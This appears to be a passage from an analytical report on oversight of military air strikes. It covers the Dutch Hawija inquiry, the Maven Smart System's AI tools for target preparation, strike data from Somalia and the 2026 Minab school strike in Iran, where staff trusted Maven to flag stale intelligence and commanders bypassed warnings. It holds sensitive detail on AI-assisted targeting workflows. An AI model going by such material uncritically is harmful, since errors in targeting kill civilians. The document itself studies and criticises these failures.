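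The commission thought that a properly staffed team could have judged the American intelligence more carefully. An intelligence officer would probably not have discovered how much explosive was in the warehouses, since the American agencies had failed to do so with far greater resources. But the officer could have asked how much there might be and, on hearing that nobody knew, advised against bombing a site so close to homes. The Americans might then have found another air force or carried out the strike themselves, so a Dutch refusal would not have guaranteed the safety of the people in Hawija.

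### What the Netherlands changed

The Dutch government replied in Minister van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025). It apologised for the civilian deaths and accepted that the Netherlands had relied entirely on American intelligence. It called this unavoidable, because the country had no independent intelligence in Iraq and could never collect as much as the Americans and their closest partners. Because the Dutch joined the targeting process only in its last stages, they could check little beyond whether others had followed the right procedures. The government admitted that its staffing in Qatar had involved more risk than necessary, but correctly noted that the commission had not concluded that better staffing would have changed the outcome.

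The main reform replaces the lone red card holder with a "National Approval Authority", an officer supported by a team that must include legal and intelligence experts. The Dutch first used such a team when their F-16s returned to the campaign in 2018. A red card holder could only veto strikes, whereas the new authority must approve each one. Either officer can prevent a strike, but in practice one who must approve it has more reason to ask what the approval is based on. The government also wants targeting specialists at home to help the team weigh the intelligence it receives.

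This adds hands-on time to each strike, and it works only if the team can see the material. The Dutch defence minister wants to place the team where the relevant information comes together, but concedes that this depends on the mission and what the allies allow. The government has promised that if it cannot get enough insight into an ally's intelligence, it will weigh that risk before joining a mission and tell parliament about it.

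Reviewers can learn from a bad strike only if the evidence of its effects survives. The morning after the Hawija strike, a Dutch F-16 filmed the damage. The defence ministry told the commission that someone had recorded over the footage, but found it at Leeuwarden air base in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report. The commission reopened its inquiry and wrote in an addendum that the video shows destruction in both the industrial zone and the neighbourhoods beside it (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). When parliament debated the addendum, one member said the strike had killed 85 civilians.

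### Dayr az Zawr and the British shifts of 2003

In September 2016, American, British, Australian and Danish aircraft attacked what the coalition took for Islamic State positions near Dayr az Zawr in eastern Syria. The men there were fighting for the Syrian government, and none of the four air forces recognised the mistake in time. The Danish practice that the commission admired in Qatar therefore did not always work either.

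CENTCOM's investigators blamed honest errors, including a tendency to read new information as confirming what staff already believed. A Russian officer, whose country was fighting on the Syrian side, rang to report the mistake on the hotline that the American and Russian militaries used to avoid accidents. He waited for his usual contact instead of telling whoever answered, so the Americans did not get the message for 27 minutes, during which the aircraft made 15 of their 37 attacks. The coalition had also given the Russians the wrong location beforehand, which made it harder for them to warn it sooner. Both the Russians and the CIA officer who recognised the mistake in Belgrade had information that the reviewers lacked, and both warnings came too late.

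A study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq offers some evidence in favour of slower decisions. In *The Evolution of Time Sensitive Targeting* (2005), John Fyfe, a US Air Force officer, looked at urgent strikes run from the American air operations centre. The British officers who led some of the shifts there took longer to make decisions, and no friendly-fire incidents occurred during those shifts.

Nobody assigned officers or targets to shifts at random, so the British may have worked at quieter hours or handled fewer strikes close to friendly troops. They may also have approved fewer strikes because they took longer, which would leave fewer chances for an accident. Friendly fire is also rare enough that luck could explain a clean record. Suppose, with invented figures, that the British led a third of the shifts and that three incidents fell at random across the campaign. The chance that all three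 would miss the British shifts is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent.

Even if British caution did prevent accidents, the Dutch could not simply have copied it at Hawija. Britain belonged to the inner group for intelligence sharing, and its officers were running the shift. They could ask for another look at a target while the staff were still working on it. The Dutch received the formal request two days before the strike, after Terry had approved the target.

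## Maven Smart System: AI in target preparation, from a US corps to NATO

The US military began using AI to search drone video in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, after the battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), takes that date from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The software came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started earlier that year because it had too few analysts to watch all its aerial footage. Beckett's interviewees complained of the same shortage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026), calls Maven arguably the US military's most significant AI project to date.

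Google helped with the early work but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the name "Maven" now covers two kinds of software. One recognises objects in images, and the other, Maven Smart System, shows those objects on a map with other intelligence and lets staff send a target on for approval.

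The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, first tried the platform in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the test did not go especially well (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By 2022 the platform was central to the corps' targeting, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, including CENTCOM, had licences for it.

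### What it does to a target package

The table shows roughly how the platform's main functions would apply to the invented warehouse full of rockets. The last column is partly inference, because public descriptions give more detail on what the tools do than on how they work.

| Function | What it does for the warehouse | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Puts drone video, radar images, intercepts and reports on one map | Mostly ordinary data handling |
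| Object detection | Draws a yellow box round the lorry behind the building | Machine learning |
| Language model | Answers questions about uploaded reports and drafts text | Machine learning |
| Matching | Ranks the aircraft that could attack, by time, distance and fuel | Possible with ordinary calculation |
| Collateral damage estimate | Helps staff estimate the casualties | Unclear, but the basic sum needs no machine learning |
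| Routing | Sends the package to each approver, then the order to the attacking unit | Ordinary workflow software |

**Data fusion** may save the most work. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources. Analysts previously had to go from one system to another, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, though his figures don't come from a time study. If the same split held for the warehouse, data collection would account for about 14 and a half of the 15 hours it took to build the package. Speeding it up would not shorten the four-day wait for a drone.

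**Object detection** does a first pass over footage that analysts might never have watched, but an analyst still has to confirm each label. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing Manson's book, reports that the early models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and at times less than 10 per cent. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps later noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with its developers to improve it.

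Correctly detecting a vehicle doesn't establish who is in it, which is the main vetting question. During the US raid on the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in Syria in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, Shabibi writes.

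Palantir later supplied a **language model**, Anthropic's Claude, through tools that let staff ask questions about documents or build their own assistants. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. At the warehouse, one might detect that the same lorry arrives every Thursday night. It might also generate an explanation, and an analyst would then have to check whether the lorry was bringing rockets or flour.

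The model may change. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon told its suppliers to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic has challenged this in court. If another company's model replaces Claude, the Pentagon will have to test the new model separately, because Claude's past errors would be of little use in predicting its replacement's.

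In the Pentagon's demonstrations of **matching**, a user picks a target and compares the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. Weaponeering is a separate job that includes choosing the fuse and aim point that will spare the flats next to the warehouse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to do this reliably, and would instead use software to show planners which weapons, aircraft and crews are available.

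*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, lists **collateral damage estimates** among the platform's tools. RUSI says that many of the tools use AI, but not which part of the estimate they perform. A program can multiply floor area by people per square metre without machine learning. Object detection could improve one input by counting people as they enter the workshop, if a camera covers the entrance at the time. The estimate would still omit the rockets' own explosion, because the method doesn't include it.

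**Routing** replaces emails, slides and telephone calls. Users can set up the steps to run one after another or at the same time. In the warehouse example, waiting for the validation board and governments at the same time would save three days, without AI. Staff could do the same by email if their commander agreed to show governments a target that the board had not yet validated.

The platform can also turn an approved target into an order for the artillery without anyone retyping it. In 2024, according to MeriTalk, General John Cogbill of the XVIII Airborne Corps distinguished between the machine learning that identifies potential targets and the digital link that then passes them to whoever would fire. The term "AI-enabled targeting" often covers both, so time saved by the digital link can easily be mistaken for time saved by machine learning.

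### Twenty people against 2,000

The best-known claim about the platform, that 20 people can do the targeting work of 2,000, seems to come from an earlier CSET study, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco interviewed current and former members of the XVIII Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and attended one of the corps' Scarlet Dragon development exercises in June 2023. These exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

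Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. Taken literally, the claim is that the corps performed as well with far fewer people, not that it was faster.

The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. The 2003 cell dealt with real civilians, real aircraft and an enemy trying to hide, whereas nobody has to consult a foreign ministry about a practice target. A time-critical cell also handles urgent targets, so it is a poor guide to the planned ones that took weeks.

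Later versions of the claim are broader. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and present it as proof that the platform can "accelerate" targeting. They also describe it as a success in deliberate targeting, although the original benchmark was a cell for urgent targets. Perhaps the corps did speed up deliberate targeting as well, but a ratio of 20 to 2,000 can't establish that.

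A smaller staff could still shorten the wait indirectly. If 20 people can do the work of a much larger team, the remaining analysts can work through packages in other queues. That would have helped early in the war against the Islamic State, but less with packages awaiting Baghdad's approval.

### Thousands of targets, and seconds instead of days

In 2024 army leaders hoped that Maven would help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported this as the ultimate goal, not a result. If 20 people shared the decisions equally and each decided alone, each would have 72 seconds per target. One commander approving all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each.

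The figure of 1,000 targets a day comes instead from the US war with Iran in 2026. CSIS says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The claim that language models add a further fivefold increase in targeting speed comes from Manson's interview with one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for maps and imagery. The figure of 5,000 targets a day may simply be 1,000 multiplied by five, rather than an observed rate.

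Output and approval time are separate quantities. Suppose a headquarters finishes 1,000 target packages a day and each takes 30 days, so 30,000 are in progress at any time. Doubling the staff might raise output to 2,000 a day without making any one package move faster. A side that has planned for a war can also prepare many targets before the first day, so the number struck that day does not show how long they took to approve.

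Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote on X on 11 March 2026 that AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. He did not name the processes, but he presumably excluded final decisions on what to shoot, since he had just said that people would always make those. AI might well cut the time needed to search a month of drone video for one lorry from days to seconds, but it would not change the schedule of a board that meets every third day.

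None of these claims includes a measured time from nominating a target to approving it. The corps may have such figures, since General Michael Kurilla, its commander when the experiments began, judged the project by how efficiently staff could handle targets. Probasco understandably left out details of how the corps used the system because it was still in operation, so outsiders have only the ratio.

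### Proposals for ammunition and air planning

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco ask where else software might bring a gain similar to cutting staff from 2,000 people to 20. Their two case studies are designs for systems that do not yet exist, so the savings are estimates.

The smaller one concerns artillery ammunition. Units that find and attack targets faster will also run out of shells faster. They now report their stocks on forms with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and logistics staff work out deliveries by phone, email and spreadsheet. The proposed system would compare those stocks with the planned targets, keep a draft order up to date and suggest delivery routes, much as parcel companies do.

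The larger one directly affects air strikes. Once a planned target is on the list, planners have to assign it an aircraft, a crew, a weapon, a refuelling tanker and a radio frequency. American doctrine allows 72 hours for this cycle, from the commander's guidance to the first flights. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flights, and adding a target after that can force changes to many other missions. One of the two authors saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion, repeatedly frustrated by the delay.

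| Stage | Time allowed | What the paper expects from software |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and ranking targets | 24 hours | One shared record in place of spreadsheets and slides |
| Weaponeering and assigning aircraft | 30 hours | People still choose the weapons; software drafts the flight schedule in minutes |
| Writing and sending the orders | 6 hours | Software writes them almost at the push of a button |

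The schedule is the most convincing part, because matching aircraft to targets resembles matching vans to parcels, which delivery companies do every day. The authors think the work might take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18.

According to the proposal, software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. The 60-hour figure seems to add together stages that overlap, since the three stages in the table run from 60 hours before the flights to 12 hours before, a span of 48 hours. The proposal also would not shorten most of the wait in the war against the Islamic State. If a target has taken four to six weeks to approve, cutting the air planning cycle from three days to one saves two days.

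Its benefit for accuracy may be greater. Staffs often keep separate copies of the target list and the no-strike list, and someone with an old copy may not know that a building has moved from one to the other. A shared record would fix that. It might also have helped before the Belgrade embassy bombing, because a single correction to the address would have reached everyone. But somebody would still have had to notice the mistake, and staff may check less if they believe the system has already checked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list reduced checking among the risks, along with automation bias and image classifiers that give wrong answers with high confidence.

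They consider obtaining the data harder than building the software. Much of what the system would need is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

### Somalia, 2017 to 2019

Maven's image recognition reached Baledogle air base in Somalia in the same month that it reached Iraq and Syria. US special forces in Somalia were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. The developers had trained their first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the work of fitting Maven into military operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

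In November 2026 Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived. The news site The Intercept published the same analysis under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The first three rows below come from a summary by Bot Mutiny, a website that reports on AI, and the last row is derived from those three.

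| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes and 19 from the higher rate. The higher rate could be due to chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a few more or fewer would change the comparison substantially.

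Maven may have contributed to the extra strikes, because it was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting. But the United States had also loosened its rules in Somalia. About three months into President Trump's first term, his administration declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, an attack required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the target also had to pose a threat to the United States before the change, but afterwards membership of al-Shabaab was enough. Fewer government agencies had to vet a strike, and lower-ranking officers could approve it. The military also made more use of private contractors.

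The looser rules took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so they already covered part of the "before" period. Splitting the records at both the rule change and Maven's arrival would help separate their effects, but it would leave even fewer strikes in each group. As it stands, the comparison can't show whether removing reviews or adding AI mattered more, because the United States did both in the same place within the same year.

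Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence AI has reduced harm. This is fair, and it counts against Maven supporters' claim that the technology makes strikes more accurate, but it does not show that AI increased harm. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which, according to the analysis itself, makes AI's role in civilian deaths almost impossible to establish. The records also predate the corps' first test of the platform in 2020, so they are more relevant to early image recognition than to the software that routes packages for approval.

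Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians when wars happen. According to Bot Mutiny, the article included no reply from the Pentagon.

US Africa Command, which ran the strikes, had long given much lower figures for civilian deaths. In early 2020 it acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks, The Intercept (2020) reported. A drone strike had killed the two, 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, as they rode in a pickup truck on 1 April 2018. American staff had watched the truck on live video and logged when each adult man got in or out, but they mistook the woman and child for a man. A military inquiry found that the staff had followed standard procedures, according to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). The strike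 came four months after Maven reached Somalia, but the timing alone does not show that anyone used Maven.

The official count later rose to five deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167 since 2007.

After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in early 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It is unclear from Moore's statement whether the software contributed to his death, since a person can misjudge who is near a rocket launcher even when an algorithm has identified the launcher correctly.

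### NATO's version and what allies may see

NATO bought a version of the platform in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, its military headquarters in Belgium. Some members had already tried the system in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. They could use it because it showed each user only the data their role and security clearance allowed.

The same feature limits what an ally can check. A French and an American planner might open the same folder on the warehouse, but only the American would see the intercepts and the informant's report.

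Maven's disclosure tool could also widen access. Before an American officer can show intelligence to an ally, someone has to check whether the rules permit it, which is often slow. The tool tracks these requests, uses a language model to search the rules, and sends approved material to partners automatically. CSIS thinks automating even part of this process could speed up sharing considerably. *Beyond Targeting* similarly suggests using software to produce a version of the daily flight orders for each partner.

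Both would save clerical time, but neither would have ended the use of two sets of flight orders over Kosovo. The United States was deliberately withholding some missions from its allies, and software that applied the release rules faster would only have blocked their release sooner.

Buying the platform also does not change who must approve a strike. A member could give its approving officer more freedom because the information arrives sooner, but that would be a political decision, and the software does not require it.

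A shared folder might have improved the review of the Hawija strike, even without AI. With access from the start, the Dutch could have asked about the quantity of explosives while there was still time to investigate. The CIA's comment about the neighbourhood could have stayed attached to the package, where every approver would see it.

All of that depends on permission to share the intelligence. Under the 2015 sharing rules, Maven would have delivered the photographs and the list of explosive detections sooner, but not the reports from human sources.

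## Iran, 2026: AI-assisted targeting at high tempo

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), the US military used AI more in Operation Epic Fury, its part of the campaign, than in any earlier conflict. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, whereas NATO's entire target list for the 78-day Kosovo war reached 976. On the first day of the war, American missiles also hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

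### A thousand targets in a day

After three weeks the Americans were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Newsmax. That is one every three to five minutes, compared with one every 86 seconds on the first day. The Pentagon does not seem to have published how long it took to approve a target.

It is also unclear how much checking staff had finished before the war. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, relaying The Economist, describes a CENTCOM database of thousands of possible targets, but many of these may have been far from finished target packages.

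The fullest account of the last days before the war is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the final days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. Planners had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, so they had a reason to schedule many targets for the first day.

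CENTCOM's commanders decided what to strike. The name and rank of the officer who approved the Minab target do not seem to be public. Hvylya also reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had fired military lawyers and loosened the rules of engagement. As in Somalia, the United States relaxed its rules and expanded its use of AI at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes on the pace of strikes.

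### What AI did in the campaign

On 11 March, Admiral Cooper confirmed that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools sift data in seconds, so leaders can decide faster | Cooper | Official statement |
| People, not AI, make the lethal decisions | Hegseth, to a Senate committee | Official statement |
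| Maven does work that used to take eight or nine systems | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | Official demonstration |
| Claude and other tools flagged potential targets | Lyngaas | Anonymous sources |
| Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes | Los Angeles Times | Anonymous people in the Pentagon's inquiry |
| Maven played a central part in the pace of strikes | Newsmax | An assumption, as the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment |

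The claim about target lists is the most useful because it concerns a specific task and includes a before-and-after comparison. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, a task that includes assessing how each target fits the operation's objectives. Saving those hours matters when planners have only days to finish, but it would hardly have shortened the four to six weeks that a planned target took in Iraq and Syria.

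### Israel, Britain and the red card

The two governments do not seem to have published how they divided the targets or whether either checked the other's. According to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, which relays the New York Times, investigators of the Minab strike examined three American organizations, CENTCOM, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Nobody has reported that an Israeli officer reviewed the target.

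Little is known about base permissions either. A photograph published by Common Dreams shows American personnel preparing guided bombs for a bomber at RAF Fairford in England on 12 March, so Britain had evidently agreed to some use of the base by then. The photograph doesn't show what conditions Britain set, or whether British consent had delayed or limited any strikes. On the first day, the US Navy was firing Tomahawk cruise missiles from a destroyer, which doesn't need a host government's permission.

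The Iran campaign is a poor test of how much AI could speed up a coalition's strike approvals. In the war against the Islamic State, strikes waited for approval from Baghdad and from the countries supplying aircraft. In Iran, the Americans didn't need the Iranian government's consent, and no partner is known to have reviewed their targets.

In *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Burak Oktenli argues that fast targeting could abolish the red card in practice. An allied officer needs time to review the target, the intelligence and the legal basis before refusing, and a process that takes seconds leaves none. But a headquarters could have Maven hold a package until every ally has replied. The pressure to skip that wait would come from commanders, who may stop asking an ally that needs two days to review what the Americans approve in minutes.

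### The dead at Minab

Two Tomahawks struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. Early reports gave higher death tolls than later ones. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) cited Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. Two weeks later, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths in total. The Minab prosecutor's final count, quoted in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), was lower still.

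| Origin of the figure | Total killed | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | 182 | 168 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of them | New York Times |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 | Livingstone |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

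The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed. It consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. It is also lower than the earlier Iranian claims, which makes it less likely that the prosecutor was trying to inflate the toll.

In March the journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that only sources tied to the Iranian government had confirmed any figures (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). She doubted reports of 65 dead boys at what the press called a girls' school, but the prosecutor later listed more boys than girls. She also said the school taught the children of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, whose base was next door, and accused Iran of using them as shields. The children of naval officers are still civilians, and the Tehran Times' *Massie forces House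 vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes that day.

The mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

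### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building used to be part of the naval compound. Cohen and colleagues describe how satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In December 2025 dozens of people were apparently playing in the courtyard.

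The DIA gave CENTCOM target coding that still marked the building as military, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Reporter.gr's *Οι ΗΠΑ ευθύνονται για το μακελειό στο δημοτικό σχολείο στο Ιράν*. CENTCOM used the agency's data to produce the coordinates. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information.

Accounts differ on how old the data was. Oktenli writes that it was about nine years out of date, which fits the completion of the dividing walls by about 2017. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Those images would date from about 2019, after the walls, the paint and the football pitch had appeared. They may have been older than reported or not detailed enough. Or perhaps the staff weren't checking whether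 the building was still part of the base, in which case newer images might not have helped.

Schools belong on the no-strike list, so presumably either this one was missing from it or staff had not matched its entry to the building. There were several other ways to discover the mistake.

| Check | What it could have shown | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| The main target database | The building had become a school | The entry still described a military site |
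| An analyst's remarks from 2019 | The site had changed | They were in a system with no connection to the main database |
| Warnings in databases | Intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Recent satellite images | Play markings and people in the courtyard | Staff used images about seven years old |
| Civilian-harm review | Who used the area | Nobody from the team looked at the site |
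| Maven | Old or inconsistent information | Some staff expected a warning, but none came |

Like the correct address in Belgrade, the remarks from 2019 never reached the databases. Connecting the two systems might have alerted the targeting staff to the change, with or without AI.

The warnings are the most troubling part because they suggest that a check worked and people overrode it. Two sources told CNN that commanders approved the strikes anyway out of "expediency", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*. It is unclear whether any warning referred to Minab itself. If the same warning covered hundreds of old entries, no one could have used it to identify which one was now a school.

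A recent image was probably the best remaining chance to catch the error. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 rules limited the age of images to 90 days. Any picture from December 2025 would have met that limit on the day of the strike, but one from 2019 was many times too old. The classified rules may have changed since, but they seem unlikely to accept a seven-year-old picture.

### Whether AI played a part

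Nobody has published evidence that AI mistook the school for a base. In March, Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, said it was too early to rule that out. Later reporting suggests an earlier mistake, because the site was already labelled as military when it was entered into Maven. It was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven may have helped to rank it, but it is unclear from the reporting how much of the recommendation came from software.

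There is better evidence that some staff trusted Maven too much. Officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some people at CENTCOM expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. Those staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. This is a form of automation bias, which more often involves accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

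A Palantir spokesperson replied that the data in the system, and the job of spotting flaws in it, were not the company's responsibility, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often form their own idea of what the software does. Palantir's software could therefore have worked as specified while staff skipped a check that they thought it was doing.

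After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. A tool like this could plausibly have flagged an old image date or, if someone had connected the systems, the analyst's remarks. No public figures exist for how many errors it misses or how many false alarms it raises. It would also help only if commanders who had reportedly bypassed earlier warnings acted on the new ones.

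### Whether more time would have saved the school

Oktenli blames the speed of the review. He contrasts Epic Fury with Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on two of the sites in about 25 minutes, and a submarine fired Tomahawks at the third. Planners had confirmed every pairing of weapon and target beforehand. In Epic Fury, he argues, a targeting cycle compressed to seconds left no time for anyone to check whether the data was current.

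The evidence does not show that approval took seconds, since Cooper did not use the word for approval itself. Bloomberg's sources said that much of the work on target lists took minutes and that the Minab site then went through a multi-stage review. The comparison is also weak because the earlier attack was small. If one target in 1,000 rests on an error like the one at Minab, an operation against three sites has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a target.

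Oktenli accepts that the nuclear sites were easier targets. He mainly argues that the process didn't require anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. If CNN's sources are right, the databases did prompt users to ask this, and commanders chose not to wait for an answer.

The opposing argument is that stale data caused such errors long before AI, as in Tabqa and in Belgrade, where about three weeks of review did not prevent the error. The Minab entry had been wrong for years before there was any time pressure, so a slower final week would have corrected it only if someone had looked at the site again.

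This explains how the mistake got into the database, but not why nobody caught it before the strike. Extra time would probably have helped more at Minab than in Belgrade, because a single clear image of Minab could have shown a playground, whereas the embassy had no markings visible from above.

Such a check could have delayed the war plan by about a day, rather than weeks, if recent images were already available. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a target with a recent image. Checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or ten hours each for 25 analysts.

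### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Biden administration had expanded the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth dismantled most of the teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. Hvylya, again relaying The Economist, reports a smaller cut at CENTCOM, to a third of the team's former size. The two reports may describe different dates or count different staff.

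At the same hypothetical 15 minutes per target, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about three working days (25 hours each). One person would need more than six weeks. These teams also did slower work, such as mapping where civilians live and developing less dangerous ways to strike.

No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The team's review had become routine but was never compulsory, so commanders could skip it without breaking a rule. Rehiring the nine people would not have been enough if planners still did not consult them. Even a full review might have missed the school if the team had relied on the same database entry.

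In October 2026, CENTCOM held a symposium at its headquarters on reducing civilian harm, with technical experts and some foreign allies. Its spokesman said the command holds such meetings periodically.

### The September hearing and the withheld report

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on 16 September 2026, which it had announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Their warning challenges Hegseth's assurance that people make the decisions. An officer with full authority to refuse a target may still have no time, or no reason, to question the file.

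American law doesn't settle how much checking that officer must do. It makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI, according to Lyngaas. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compared the Pentagon's current approach to sprinting with scissors.

The Pentagon's own findings would be better evidence than anonymous interviews, but it has not released them. According to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), some staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and Reuters reported the initial finding on 5 March. Later that month, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawmakers say a first version of the report was ready in April.

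The DIA had also not begun its usual detailed assessment of the strike by early July, according to CNN's sources. One accused CENTCOM of blocking anyone from looking into it. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the assessment. The sources also said only a few officers could see the findings, so other commanders still striking Iran could not learn from them.

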